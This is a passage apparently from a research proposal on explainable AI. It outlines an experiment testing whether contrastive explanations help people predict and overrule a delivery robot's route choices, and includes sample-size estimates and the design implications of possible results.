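The delivery robot would need at least three routes, because with only two, the participant's foil and the robot's second choice would always be the same. The researchers should also use an agent whose reasons they know, such as one that chooses by adding up separate rewards. Otherwise, a poor result might only mean that the explanations were false.

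Participants would then predict the robot's route in new situations, with no explanation on the screen, both immediately and a day later. In a final round, they would decide whether to overrule the robot's choices, some of which would be wrong. Another set of participants would receive complete or contrastive descriptions of the whole policy. Some of them would first work with the old robot for several days, to test whether the effort that Narayanan and colleagues measured disappears with familiarity.

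Such an experiment would have to be larger than most so far, but it is feasible. It would need about 290 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in correct predictions. If each person answered 16 questions and their answers were slightly correlated (0.1), that would take about 45 people per group. Testing whether the benefit of contrast differs between single choices and whole policies would take about twice as many people per group.

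If contrast with the participant's own prediction produced the best results, designers would have good reason to find out what a user expected before explaining the agent's action. If equally short reasons without a comparison did just as well, the benefit would come from brevity, and designers could skip most of the work of finding and simulating foils. If people who read all the reasons predicted the robot best a day later, contrastive answers would save reading time but teach people less.
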